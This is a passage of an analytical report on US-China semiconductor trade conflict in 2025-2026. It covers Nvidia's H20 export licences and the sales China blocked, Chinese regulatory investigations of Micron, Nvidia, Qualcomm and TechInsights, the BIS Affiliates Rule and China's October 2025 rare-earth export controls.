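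The H20 compares best with the H200 when it serves one user at a time. A company with many users can have the chip read the model from memory once and calculate the next token for all of them together. The chip then does more arithmetic for each read, so the H200's extra processing power matters more. The H20 is still useful for running models, but it comes close to the H200 only for some kinds of inference.

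Inference has become more important because reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee, who had supported the April ban, made this argument in a letter to Lutnick on 18 July. Citing his committee's investigation, he wrote that H20s had directly enabled the Chinese company DeepSeek to develop its reasoning model, R1. Developers train such models partly by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the good attempts, so a chip that is good at inference can also help with training.

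Moolenaar also pointed to the Chinese technology company Tencent, which had reportedly used H20s to train a model called Hunyuan-Large. He thought the training had "almost certainly" needed a system above the US supercomputer threshold, but he was inferring the system's size from the size of the project, which is weaker evidence than a record of the system itself. If he was right, the supercomputer danger that officials had described in April had already materialised, even though the H20 was supposed to be poor at training.

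Moolenaar also rejected the "fourth best" argument. Lutnick was comparing the H20 with Nvidia's other chips, but China could not legally buy the better ones. Moolenaar wanted to compare it with the chips that Chinese companies could get at home in large numbers. He proposed that the Commerce Department set a moving limit, slightly above what Chinese manufacturers could produce at the time.

Lutnick claimed that the H20 was comparable to Huawei's best chip. Moolenaar disagreed, writing that the H20 "significantly outperforms" anything Huawei could make, particularly in memory. His claim is too broad, because BIS's May guidance treated three of Huawei's Ascend chips as exceeding the performance thresholds that Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay under. Huawei was therefore ahead on processing power, and the case for the H20's superiority rests on its memory.

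Moolenaar had a stronger argument about quantity. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told Congress in June that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. The American company xAI already had more than that in a single data centre. Even at $20,000 per H20, the $8 billion of sales that Nvidia expected to lose in one quarter would have amounted to 400,000 chips, twice Huawei's estimated output for the year. Kessler had an interest in giving a low figure, since it suggested that the controls were working, but Huawei's output would have to be several times higher to change the comparison much.

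Huawei's output also matters for the dependence argument. Lutnick said China was "more than capable" of building its own chips, so a ban would mostly push customers towards Huawei. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had similarly warned about other countries turning to Chinese AI technology. Moolenaar replied that Chinese manufacturers could not replace Nvidia at that scale. In the short run he was probably right. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, each H20 adds to China's total computing power and takes no sale from Huawei. Over several years the argument for selling is stronger, because a protected home market gives Huawei more money to expand and Chinese programmers a reason to write software for its chips.

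Moolenaar's second objection to the dependence argument was that China could use American chips to make Chinese models the world standard, because DeepSeek releases its models free for anyone to use. The United States would then keep its hardware customers but lose users of its AI models. Lutnick and Moolenaar both wanted the world to rely on American technology, but they disagreed about whether chips or models mattered more.

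About twenty former officials and other specialists also urged Lutnick in late July to restore the ban. They included Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. The group too thought the H20 seriously helped Chinese AI, so the dispute did not simply follow party lines.

In his letter, Moolenaar asked the Commerce Department to assess what had changed since the ban and to brief him by 8 August on how it would judge applications. He did not mention magnets. A letter of 27 July, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025), objected to the use of chip controls "as a bargaining chip in trade negotiations". It also quoted the law under which BIS acts, which is meant to restrict goods that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential.

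The passage quoted in the letter weakens the legal point, because it also allows controls that significantly further US foreign policy, and an administration could argue that getting magnets for American factories does so. But officials had not justified the April restriction that way, and had instead told Nvidia that they were concerned about supercomputers.

### Licences without sales

According to Nvidia's filings, the government issued the first licences in August 2025, although Fortune (2025) reported that it had begun issuing them in July. The administration also wanted 15 per cent of the revenue from the sales. On 27 August Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold no H20s to customers based in China in the quarter ending 27 July. It had sold about $650 million of them to a customer elsewhere, so Windsor had slightly underestimated demand outside China.

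Nvidia left Chinese sales out of its forecast for the next quarter, but its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said they could reach $5 billion if geopolitical problems eased, according to Fortune (2025). Sales that quarter came to about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of the November earnings call. Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2026 puts total revenue under the August licences at about $60 million.

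| Period | H20 revenue | What Nvidia had expected or could not ship |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter to April 2025 | $4.6 billion, before the licence requirement | A further $2.5 billion it could not ship |
| Quarter to July 2025 | None from customers based in China | About $8 billion lost to the requirement |
| Quarter to October 2025 | About $50 million | As much as $5 billion if tensions eased |
| All sales under the August 2025 licences | About $60 million | – |

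The licensed sales brought in $60 million, a little over 1 per cent of what Nvidia had earned from the H20 in part of a single quarter. At any plausible price, that amounts to only a few thousand chips, not the "large volumes" Moolenaar had worried about.

Nvidia (2026) blames the Chinese government for its unsold stock of H20s, stating in its quarterly report of August 2026 that the United States granted licences but that the sales "were restricted by the PRC government". Bloomberg had reported on 12 August 2025 that Chinese officials were discouraging companies from using the chip, especially for government work. Even without a formal ban, an official warning can be enough to make large Chinese technology companies cancel an order, because they depend on the government's goodwill.

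Beijing also publicly questioned whether the H20 contained hidden vulnerabilities, and its internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July. Nvidia denied this and blamed the suspicion partly on bills in the US Congress that would require tracking and similar functions in its chips to make smuggling harder. A chip that reports its location to an American company looks like a security risk to a Chinese buyer, whether or not the H20 has any such function. The effort to enforce the export controls therefore made it harder for Nvidia to sell chips that the controls allowed.

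A change in official policy explains the sudden fall in H20 orders much better than weak demand does. Kress said large orders had "never materialized" because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). Competition probably played some part, but Chinese companies had rushed to order the H20 in July, and Huawei could not have increased its output enough within a few weeks to replace Nvidia.

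China had several possible reasons to refuse the H20. It wanted to build up its own chip industry, and Lutnick had just said on television that the sales were meant to keep Chinese companies reliant on American technology. His remark may have helped him defend the decision in Washington, but it gave Chinese officials an argument for rejecting the chip. They may also have been holding out for a better chip, but that cannot fully explain the refusal, because Nvidia reports that Beijing restricted sales of the much more powerful H200 too, after the United States began to license it in 2026.

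China's refusal of the H20 did not undo the exchange of chips for magnets. Its magnet exports to the United States had already recovered by July, before Nvidia made any licensed sales. The promise of the H20 may have helped, but the United States had also removed the software, ethane and engine restrictions by then, and the timing cannot show which of these mattered. The United States either obtained magnets partly by promising access to a chip that China then hardly bought, or reversed a security decision and gained nothing from it.

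Because Beijing refused the chips, the second half of 2025 also offers little evidence of whether Moolenaar or Lutnick was right about the H20. Chinese companies did not get the large amount of computing power that Moolenaar feared, because their own government stopped them. Lutnick had hoped the sales would keep them dependent on Nvidia, but that did not happen either. In November 2026 Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter still assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

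The main consequence for later negotiations was that the United States lost leverage. In July it could offer a chip that Chinese companies were queuing to buy. Once Beijing had discouraged them from buying it, a threat to ban the H20 again would have worried Nvidia more than the Chinese government. China's magnet licences still gave it leverage, because American carmakers had no other supplier.

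## China's investigations of US chipmakers

Magnet licences gave China most of its leverage in 2025, but Chinese regulators also investigated American chip companies under competition, trade and cybersecurity law. After the Busan summit that autumn, the White House announced that China would end these investigations, so at least one government regarded them as something to trade. But some of the cases had independent legal grounds, and the complaint against Qualcomm, which designs smartphone chips, was fairly strong.

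### The restriction on Micron in 2023

On 31 March 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, opened a security review of Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment the previous October, and Japan announced its own equipment controls on the day the review began. On 21 May the regulator said Micron's products posed serious security risks and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. It didn't publicly describe the flaws.

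Micron was a convenient target because South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make similar chips, so Chinese customers could switch suppliers without much harm. Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, called China's restriction on Micron economic coercion, but the United States did not ease export controls to get it lifted. It was still in force in October 2025, when Reuters reported that Micron planned to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China.

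Beijing either failed to win a concession for lifting the restriction or never meant to lift it. A case that looks like retaliation can also shift orders to domestic suppliers, and it does this most effectively if it stays in place.

### Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox

Nvidia bought Mellanox, an Israeli networking company, for about $7 billion in 2020. Mellanox's technology lets thousands of processors work together, and it helped Nvidia become dominant in data centres. China's competition regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), approved the purchase that April with restrictive conditions. It was concerned that the merger could limit competition in AI processors and networking equipment, according to Xinhua's *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025).

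On 9 December 2024, a week after the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, SAMR opened an investigation into whether Nvidia had kept to the conditions. On 15 September 2025, SAMR announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated both the conditions and China's Anti-Monopoly Law. According to Nvidia's August 2026 quarterly report, US export controls required the company to offer "degraded products" in China, and SAMR regarded this as unfair discrimination against Chinese customers.

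The finding has some legal basis. Nvidia accepted the conditions in return for approval of a valuable deal, more than two years before the United States restricted its chips, and competition authorities in other countries also punish companies that break such promises. But Nvidia could not sell its best chips in China without a US licence. SAMR was in effect treating compliance with American export controls as an offence under Chinese law, and only Washington could lift those controls. SAMR also faulted Nvidia for selling inferior chips to Chinese customers while other Chinese officials were telling those customers not to buy them.

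When the case opened, Nvidia said it "competes on merit", according to Caixin (2025). In later filings, the company attributed the alleged discrimination to its compliance with US law.

Fortune (2025) put Nvidia's possible fine at between 1 and 5 per cent of its previous year's sales in China. Those sales were about $17 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, so the fine would be roughly $170 million to $850 million. Caixin gives a maximum of 10 per cent of the previous year's revenue, which would be at least $1.7 billion. Even $1.7 billion is well below the $4.5 billion that Nvidia wrote off because of the American restriction on the H20. Nvidia probably has more to fear from an order restricting its networking business, which its filing lists as a possible penalty.

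The 2020 approval may also have given China influence over where Nvidia keeps its technology. SAMR imposed seven conditions and kept two of them secret. On 2 December 2026, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee, said Nvidia's general counsel had told Congress in a closed interview that the company had agreed not to move critical technology to the United States. Moolenaar, who has long opposed Nvidia's sales to China, did not specify the technology or say whether the promise still applies. Reuters could not establish whether the promise was one of the secret conditions, according to *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026).

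### The summons over the H20

China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 and asked it to explain alleged "back doors", hidden functions that would let an outsider control or disable a chip. The regulator cited Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and Jensen Huang said the chips posed no threat to Chinese security, Fortune reported.

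The summons was less formal than the review of Micron. The regulator did not announce an investigation, set a deadline or impose a penalty. The summons makes more sense as part of Beijing's effort to discourage Chinese companies from buying the H20 than as retaliation, since the United States had agreed two weeks earlier to let Nvidia sell the chip again.

### Analog chips and the discrimination inquiry

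On 13 September 2025 MOFCOM opened an anti-dumping investigation into two kinds of analog chips made in the United States: interface chips, which pass data between components, and gate drivers, which switch power on and off. Analog chips process continuous signals such as sound, temperature and voltage, and are used in cars, phones and industrial equipment. Texas Instruments and Analog Devices sell such chips. Dumping means exporting a good for less than its normal price in the exporter's home market, and Chinese law allows MOFCOM to impose duties if this harms Chinese producers.

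The Jiangsu Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies in an eastern Chinese province, filed its petition on 23 July, before the autumn talks, according to MLex's *China's Mofcom launches anti-dumping probe into certain US analog IC chips* (2025). MOFCOM had announced an inquiry into harm to Chinese makers of older types of chip as early as January, according to Ahmad's *China Investigates U.S. Semiconductor Subsidies Over Market Harm* (2025). Wei's *China Probe on US Analog Chips Could Unlock USD350 Million Market* (2025) put the opportunity that the analog chip probe could create for Chinese producers at about 2.5 billion yuan.

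In its statement opening the case, MOFCOM said imports of the two products had risen by 37 per cent between 2022 and 2024 while their prices fell by 52 per cent. If the first figure refers to volume, the value of the imports fell by about a third. A price drop that large could hurt Chinese producers, but it doesn't prove dumping, because chip prices also fell when the shortages of 2021 and 2022 ended. To prove it, MOFCOM needed to compare American and Chinese prices. On 22 October it published questionnaires asking companies for their sales in China and their costs and profits in both countries, according to Bloomberg's *China Seeks Sensitive Data From US Firms in Semiconductor Probe* (2025).

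A later surge in imports adds little to the case. S&P Global's *Picture This* (2025) reports that Chinese imports of American analog chips reached a record high in July 2025, 324.9 per cent above a year earlier. But the investigation covers sales in 2024, according to a notice from the US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration. Part of the surge also probably came from buyers who had postponed orders until China cut its tariffs in May.

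S&P Global considers American supplies small overall, but *China's semiconductor strategy* (Catarata, 2025) estimates that Texas Instruments, ON Semiconductor, Analog Devices and Broadcom together hold 41 per cent of the Chinese market. Both claims can be true if these companies make many of their chips outside the United States, in which case a duty on American-made chips would affect only part of their business.

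MOFCOM made its case look political. Its spokesperson began the statement by accusing the United States of abusing export controls to suppress China's chip and AI industries, and only then discussed prices. On the same day, the ministry opened a related inquiry into whether American restrictions discriminate against the Chinese chip industry. China's Foreign Trade Law allows it to retaliate against other countries' discriminatory measures. Nobody disputed that the American restrictions were aimed at China, so the main open question was how China would respond.

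### Qualcomm's purchase of Autotalks

In May 2023, Qualcomm announced that it would buy Autotalks, an Israeli company whose chips let cars exchange safety information with each other and with roadside equipment. The deal was too small to require automatic notification in China, but SAMR can demand notification of smaller deals that may harm competition.

SAMR says it did so in March 2024, and that Qualcomm replied that it would abandon the purchase. Qualcomm then completed the deal in June 2025 without contacting SAMR. SAMR received a tip-off and opened a case on 10 October, according to MLex's *China says Qualcomm admits to facts in unreported Autotalks deal* (2025). Two days later SAMR announced that Qualcomm had acknowledged the facts.

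British records support part of this chronology. On 15 and 22 March 2024, Qualcomm assured the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which was reviewing the same deal, that it had abandoned the merger, according to the CMA's *Qualcomm Incorporated / Autotalks Ltd merger inquiry*. Qualcomm blamed a "lack of regulatory approvals in a timely manner", in a statement quoted in MergerLinks' *Qualcomm failed to acquire Autotalks* (2023).

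Qualcomm did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about the admission, according to Calcalist, so the public account of it comes from SAMR. The company might argue that the 2025 purchase was a new transaction and needed a new request. But if SAMR did tell Qualcomm that it wanted to review the deal, SAMR had good reason to object when the company went ahead without asking.

SAMR had a legal basis for its case, but the law does not explain why it waited until October. Qualcomm had publicly announced the completed purchase in June. SAMR opened its investigation the day after MOFCOM announced broad new controls on rare earths.

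### The listing of TechInsights

TechInsights is a Canadian research firm that takes chips apart to find out how they work and who made them. In early October 2025 it reported finding components from Samsung, SK Hynix and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Such findings help BIS see where Huawei gets parts that export controls are meant to keep from it.

On 9 October MOFCOM put TechInsights on its unreliable entity list, along with a group of mostly defence-related organisations. The listing barred Chinese companies and individuals from doing business with the firm or giving it information. MOFCOM accused the listed organisations of military cooperation with Taiwan, hostile statements about China or helping foreign governments to suppress Chinese companies. The last charge fits TechInsights best, so the listing amounts to a penalty for publishing research. Of all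 the Chinese actions against the industry in 2025, this is the hardest to describe as ordinary business regulation.

### What the timing proves

| Date | Chinese action | US measure or negotiating round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2024 | – | New US limits on memory chips and chipmaking equipment |
| 9 December 2024 | SAMR opens the Nvidia case | – |
| 16 January 2025 | MOFCOM announces an inquiry into older types of chip | The US publishes a worldwide licensing rule for AI chips the same week |
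| 28–29 July 2025 | – | Stockholm talks |
| 31 July 2025 | Internet regulator summons Nvidia | – |
| 12 September 2025 | – | BIS adds 23 Chinese companies to the Entity List |
| 13 September 2025 | MOFCOM opens the analog-chip and discrimination cases | – |
| 14–15 September 2025 | SAMR announces its Nvidia finding (15 September) | Madrid talks |
| 29 September 2025 | – | BIS issues the Affiliates Rule |
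| 9 October 2025 | MOFCOM lists TechInsights | – |
| 10 October 2025 | SAMR opens the Qualcomm case | – |
| 22 October 2025 | MOFCOM issues the analog-chip questionnaires | – |
| 25–26 October 2025 | – | Kuala Lumpur talks |

A case opening shortly before a negotiating round is weak evidence on its own that the timing was deliberate. The two governments held five rounds between May and October 2025, and every day between the first and the last was within 25 days of a round. The Qualcomm case opened about two weeks before the Kuala Lumpur talks, which could easily have happened by chance.

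The cluster of announcements around the Madrid talks is harder to dismiss, because two Chinese agencies made three against the American chip industry in three days. Analysts cited by Fortune saw the Nvidia finding as an attempt to gain leverage in the talks. *China accuses NVIDIA of violating anti-monopoly laws* (Duong, 2025) cites the Financial Post as reporting that SAMR had reached its conclusions several weeks earlier and delayed the announcement. If this second-hand report is right, officials chose the date for reasons other than the progress of the investigation.

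MOFCOM opened its two cases one day after BIS blacklisted 23 Chinese companies and one day before the Madrid talks, so China could have been retaliating or preparing to bargain. The timing also doesn't show that any allegation was false, because a regulator can hold back a sound case until it becomes useful, as may well have happened with Qualcomm.

### Why investigations are useful in a negotiation

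A government gives up very little by opening an investigation. When China restricts magnet exports, its own producers lose sales and foreign customers look for other suppliers. A SAMR notice about Nvidia does not immediately hurt Chinese companies, but it may alarm Nvidia's investors. Nvidia's shares fell by more than 2 per cent in early trading on the day of the preliminary finding.

Regulators can also control how long a review takes. In 2018, during Trump's first trade war with China, Qualcomm abandoned a $44 billion purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP because Chinese regulators had not approved it by the deadline. The regulators never had to reject the deal or justify a rejection.

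A government can also close a case without admitting that it was political. In February 2018 MOFCOM opened an anti-dumping investigation into American sorghum, a grain used in animal feed, and in April it demanded deposits of 178.6 per cent from importers. It dropped the case on 18 May, while Chinese negotiators were in Washington, saying that duties would raise costs for Chinese consumers. Chinese rules allow MOFCOM to end an anti-dumping case when the industry withdraws its complaint, so officials can present a concession to another government as a trade association's decision.

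Investigations put less direct pressure on Washington than the magnet controls did. A fine on Nvidia would not stop an American factory, and it would matter in trade talks only if the administration cared enough about the company to make concessions. Cases that lead to duties also cost China more. In September 2026, China demanded cash deposits of up to 99.2 per cent on Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical used in chipmaking (Stan, 2026, *China hits Japanese chip chemical with 99.2% duty*). The deposits hurt Japanese suppliers, but Chinese chipmakers that still need the chemical also have to pay more or find another source.

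The United States has a similar tool. In December 2025 it concluded a nearly year-long inquiry that found unfair practices in China's chip sector, but it put off any additional tariffs until at least mid-2027, according to Bloomberg's *US Holds Off on New Chinese Chip Tariffs Amid Trump-Xi Truce* (2025). The administration could therefore keep the threat of tariffs without disturbing the truce.

### What became of the cases

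On 1 November 2025 the White House announced that China would "terminate its various investigations" of American companies in the chip supply chain, including the antitrust and anti-dumping cases, according to a summary by the law firm Thompson Hine. SupplyChainBrain, a trade publication, reported that this covered Nvidia and Qualcomm. A summary of the talks that China's commerce ministry issued two days earlier mentioned only a consensus on handling cases that involved individual companies, which the ministry could satisfy by slowing a case down rather than ending it.

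The anti-dumping case appears to have been dormant in mid-2026, but not formally ended. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce closes consultation on anti-dumping investigation* records that MOFCOM closed its consultation on 28 November, four weeks after the White House announcement, although this may be the deadline the ministry had set in October. By June 2026 the tracker listed neither a duty nor a termination. MOFCOM was due to decide by 13 September 2026, and Chinese rules allow it to extend that deadline by up to six months.

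The White House's terms may not cover the discrimination inquiry, because they refer to investigations into companies and the inquiry targets US government measures. MOFCOM had planned to complete the inquiry in about three months, by mid-December 2025. The summons over the H20 never became a formal case, so there was nothing to terminate. The terms also do not cover the restriction on Micron, which was a completed decision from 2023.

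China also promised to suspend or remove the retaliatory measures it had taken against the United States since 4 March 2025, including the listing of "certain U.S. companies". It is unclear whether this promise covers TechInsights, which was listed after that date but is Canadian. China interpreted a similar promise narrowly after the Geneva talks.

The status of the Qualcomm case is also unclear. The legal note in Qualcomm's quarterly report for June 2026 describes disputes with ParkerVision and Arm but doesn't mention Autotalks. SAMR may have closed the case, or Qualcomm may consider it too small to list. Elsewhere in the report, the company warns in general terms that governments have investigated its acquisitions after it completed them.

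There is better evidence that the Nvidia case stayed open after the promise. Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation released preliminary findings* listed no further step by May 2026. In August 2026, nearly ten months after the White House announcement, Nvidia still warned investors about what would happen "if regulators conclude" that it had broken the Mellanox conditions. Companies are slow to drop such warnings, but Nvidia had good reason to report a formal closure. SAMR is not known to have fined Nvidia, so the company has had some relief in practice, but China still has a preliminary finding that it could act on if the truce fails.

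## The US Affiliates Rule and China's October 2025 controls

The Chinese cases against Nvidia and Qualcomm coincided with a larger fight over export controls. On 29 September 2025, two weeks after the Madrid talks, BIS extended Entity List restrictions to thousands of companies not named on the list. On 9 October MOFCOM claimed the right to license some rare-earth goods made outside China. Both measures affected companies in third countries, and each government later suspended its own in exchange for the other doing the same.

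### How the Affiliates Rule works

Before the rule, an Entity List entry covered a company and its branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries. A listed firm could register a new company and buy American goods through it until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) noticed and listed that one too. Huawei alone had 131 subsidiaries outside the restrictions in the summer of 2025, according to The Wire China. In *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025), BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said the agency was "closing the loopholes".

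The rule, published in the Federal Register (2025), restricts any foreign company in which one or more listed parties own at least 50 per cent. BIS took the threshold from the US Treasury, which has long used it for financial sanctions.

Suppose companies A and B are both on the Entity List. A owns 30 per cent of a factory, B owns 25 per cent and an unlisted investor owns the rest. Neither A nor B has a majority, but an American exporter has to add their stakes together. The total is 55 per cent, so the exporter must treat the factory as if BIS had listed it. If BIS applies a presumption of denial to A and case-by-case review to B, the factory gets A's stricter policy, regardless of which of the two owns more.

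If B owned only 15 per cent, the total would be 45 per cent and the rule would not apply automatically. The exporter would still have to check further, because BIS regards a large minority stake as a warning sign.

The exporter also has to look at what the factory owns. If the factory holds half of another company, the rule covers that company too, although A and B's combined economic share of it is only 27.5 per cent. The law firm Davis Polk describes a factory that the rule would not cover, even though a listed company's economic share of it is about 69 per cent. The listed company owns 40 per cent of the factory directly and 49 per cent of a holding company that owns the other 60 per cent. The holding company's stake doesn't count because the listed company owns less than half of the holding company. The Treasury counts indirect stakes this way, and Davis Polk expects BIS to do the same,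 though BIS has not explicitly said so.

Control is also not part of the test, so a listed company can own 49 per cent of a business and run it without triggering the rule, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*. The simplest way around the rule is therefore to sell a small stake to a friendly investor. BIS kept the power to list such businesses by name and asked for comments on whether to lower the threshold.

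The rule moved much of the work of identifying restricted companies from BIS to exporters. The government's public screening list no longer includes every restricted company, so exporters have to investigate who owns their customers. An exporter that knows a customer has a listed owner but doesn't know the size of the stake must find out, get a licence or use an exemption. BIS can penalise exporters even for good-faith mistakes.

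Estimates of how many companies the rule reached vary widely:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| WireScreen | More than 20,000 Chinese entities, including some that have closed |
| Kharon | Thousands of subsidiaries in nearly 100 jurisdictions |
| MOFCOM | Thousands of Chinese companies |

WireScreen (2025) compared its figure with the roughly 1,300 China-related parties already on the list. It found that only about a third of listed companies had an active subsidiary above the threshold, which means that much of the increase comes from large corporate groups. Kharon (2025), which published its estimate in June, found that most of the subsidiaries were in China and Russia, but hundreds were in places such as the European Union, Britain, Japan and Singapore. Both firms sell ownership data to exporters, so they benefit from a rule that makes such data necessary.

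BIS expected only 245 more licence applications a year. The rule could have restricted thousands more companies and still produced so few applications, because many of those companies buy nothing from the United States and exporters seldom apply for a licence they expect BIS to refuse. But the estimate suggests that the number of companies is a poor guide to how much trade the rule would have stopped.

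There is good evidence that BIS meant the rule to deny technology to listed firms. The rule addressed a real gap, and BIS consulted the Departments of Defense, Energy, State and the Treasury, which it had not done for some of the May restrictions. BIS also wrote that the old standard did not adequately protect national security. That statement became awkward when BIS suspended the rule for a year and returned to the old standard (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

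### China's announcements of 9 October

MOFCOM issued six announcements on export controls on 9 October, some of them jointly with the customs administration. Geopolitechs (2025) summarises their contents:

| Announcement | What it controls | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| No. 55 | Synthetic diamond and other very hard materials | 8 November |
| No. 56 | Equipment and raw materials for producing rare earths | 8 November |
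| No. 57 | Holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium | 8 November |
| No. 58 | High-performance lithium batteries, their materials and the equipment to make them | 8 November |
| No. 61 | Some rare-earth goods outside China | 9 October and 1 December |
| No. 62 | Technology for mining, refining and recycling rare earths and making magnets | 9 October |

The new list added five rare earths to the seven restricted in April, bringing the total under control to twelve of the seventeen. Announcement 62 also barred Chinese citizens and companies from helping foreign rare-earth mines, refineries or magnet plants without a licence. This could slow construction of the foreign plants that would make China's controls less effective.

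Announcement 61 worried foreign governments most. The April rules applied to goods leaving China. The new ones also required a foreign company to get a Chinese licence before exporting certain goods from one foreign country to another. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) covers three groups of goods:

- Foreign-made goods on a list of heat-resistant magnets, parts containing them and sputtering targets (pieces of metal from which chipmakers deposit thin films), if controlled Chinese rare earths make up at least 0.1 per cent of their value.
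- Listed goods made abroad with certain rare-earth technologies, with no minimum value.
- Listed goods that originally came from China.

The law firm Jones Day reads the second group as covering goods made with Chinese technology, but in the English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the goods must also contain Chinese rare earths. A magnet factory that uses Australian ore and a Chinese process would need a licence under Jones Day's reading but not under CSET's translation.

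China had borrowed much of this from the United States, which has long controlled foreign goods that contain American parts or depend on American technology. MOFCOM pointed out that the American value threshold can be as low as zero. The Chinese notice also has its own 50 per cent ownership rule, under which MOFCOM said it would normally refuse licences for subsidiaries at least half owned by companies on its control and watch lists. It said it would normally refuse them for the listed companies themselves and for foreign military users too.

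Licence applications get case-by-case review if the rare-earth goods would be used to develop or make processors of 14 nanometres or smaller, memory chips with 256 or more layers, or the equipment and materials for making either. Smaller nanometre figures refer to newer manufacturing methods, and all leading AI chips are well within the limit. The same review applies to rare-earth goods for research on AI "with potential military uses". That category is hard to separate from goods that could improve "potential military capabilities", for which MOFCOM said it would normally refuse a licence, so it could apply the stricter policy to much AI research.

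### A chip tool with a Chinese magnet

Suppose a Japanese company builds a $10 million machine for inspecting advanced chips and sells it to a factory in South Korea. The machine contains a $2,000 motor from Germany, and the motor contains a $200 magnet, also made in Germany, with $20 of Chinese dysprosium in it. With these invented figures, the dysprosium is 10% of the magnet's value, 1% of the motor's and 0.0002% of the machine's, so whether it exceeds the threshold can depend on which item the threshold applies to.

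| Item | Value | Share of value from Chinese dysprosium | At or above 0.1 per cent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | $200 | 10 per cent | Yes |
| Motor | $2,000 | 1 per cent | Yes |
| Complete machine | $10 million | 0.0002 per cent | No |

The Japanese company would probably not need a Chinese licence to ship the machine to South Korea. The machine would have to contain $10,000 of controlled Chinese rare earths to reach the threshold, and it is unclear whether a complete machine is on the list.

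But the German company would need a licence to ship the motor to Japan. MOFCOM would decide case by case because the motor is for equipment used to test advanced chips, so it could hold up the machine by withholding a licence for a $2,000 part. The Japanese company would also need a licence each time it sent a spare motor to South Korea.

ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, also needs several rare-earth compounds for its extreme ultraviolet machines, according to Caixin Global (2025). Reuters (2025) reported that ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said the company had stocks and alternatives for the short term but was more concerned about the next three years.

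US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer described a much broader rule, under which a company that made a smartphone in South Korea and sold it in Australia would need China's approval because the phone's chips might include Chinese materials. According to Geopolitechs, MOFCOM replied that the controls on foreign-made goods covered only magnets, related components and sputtering targets.

The list of goods supports MOFCOM, since it includes neither phones nor chips. But MOFCOM also published a warning for sellers to pass on to their customers, and its wording extends the licence requirement to any independently usable product in which controlled Chinese rare earths exceed 0.1 per cent of the value. For an $800 phone, the threshold would be 80 cents. Greer exaggerated, but a cautious company could not have relied on MOFCOM's narrower answer.

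### The dispute over who escalated

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14–15 September | Madrid talks |
| 19 September | Trump and Xi speak by telephone |
| 29 September | BIS issues the Affiliates Rule |
| 3 October | The United States publishes details of its planned port fees on Chinese ships |
| 9 October | MOFCOM announces its new controls |
| 10 October | China announces port fees on American ships; Trump threatens new tariffs and software controls |

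In a statement on 12 October, MOFCOM blamed the United States, saying Washington had introduced a "string of new restrictive measures" within 20 days of the Madrid talks, including the Affiliates Rule and new entries on the Entity List. Chinese officials had some reason to expect restraint. According to Geopolitechs, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly offered China a promise of no new technology restrictions. *Hall of Mirrors*, a paper from the Egmont Institute, a Belgian think tank, also says that both sides appeared to have agreed in Madrid to avoid further escalation.

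MOFCOM had condemned the Affiliates Rule about an hour after its announcement and promised "necessary measures". The Chinese notice also imitated the American rule's ownership threshold, and Jones Day considers this an apparent direct response. Some of Beijing's other examples are weaker. The United States had announced the port fees in April, long before the Madrid talks, so they were no surprise.

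Bessent said China had intended to act "all along". According to Lawder and Shalal of Reuters, he said China's trade negotiator Li Chenggang had threatened in August to "unleash chaos on the global system" if the United States went ahead with the port fees. If that is accurate, China was considering drastic action a month before the Affiliates Rule. But Li made the threat in response to the planned American port fees, which partly supports Beijing's claim that it was retaliating.

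The documents are better evidence that China had prepared the controls in advance. In October 2024, Article 49 of China's regulations on dual-use items gave MOFCOM the power to control foreign-made goods. Geopolitechs also cites South Korean reports that, after the April controls, Beijing told manufacturers in South Korea not to supply US military contractors with equipment containing Chinese heavy rare earths. MOFCOM published its six announcements, with long technical lists, only ten days after the Affiliates Rule and on the first working day after a national holiday, so officials had almost certainly drafted most of them earlier. Even Ren Yi, a Chinese commentator who defended the measures as retaliation, wrote that such a system could not be built overnight.

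The American rule was also long in preparation, so if long preparation is evidence of bad faith, it counts against both governments. At his Senate hearing in April, Landon Heid, Trump's nominee to run export licensing, called a 50 per cent test a "simple fix", and by June Bloomberg was reporting that the rule could come within weeks. China therefore had months to prepare a reply, including its own ownership rule.

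The most plausible explanation is that China had the controls largely ready and the Affiliates Rule helped persuade it to use them in October. China also had other reasons to impose them. Trump and Xi were due to meet in South Korea at the end of the month, and CSIS's *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (2025) argues that the controls strengthened Beijing's position for the talks. The Egmont Institute says the controls could also discourage Chinese companies from moving production abroad.

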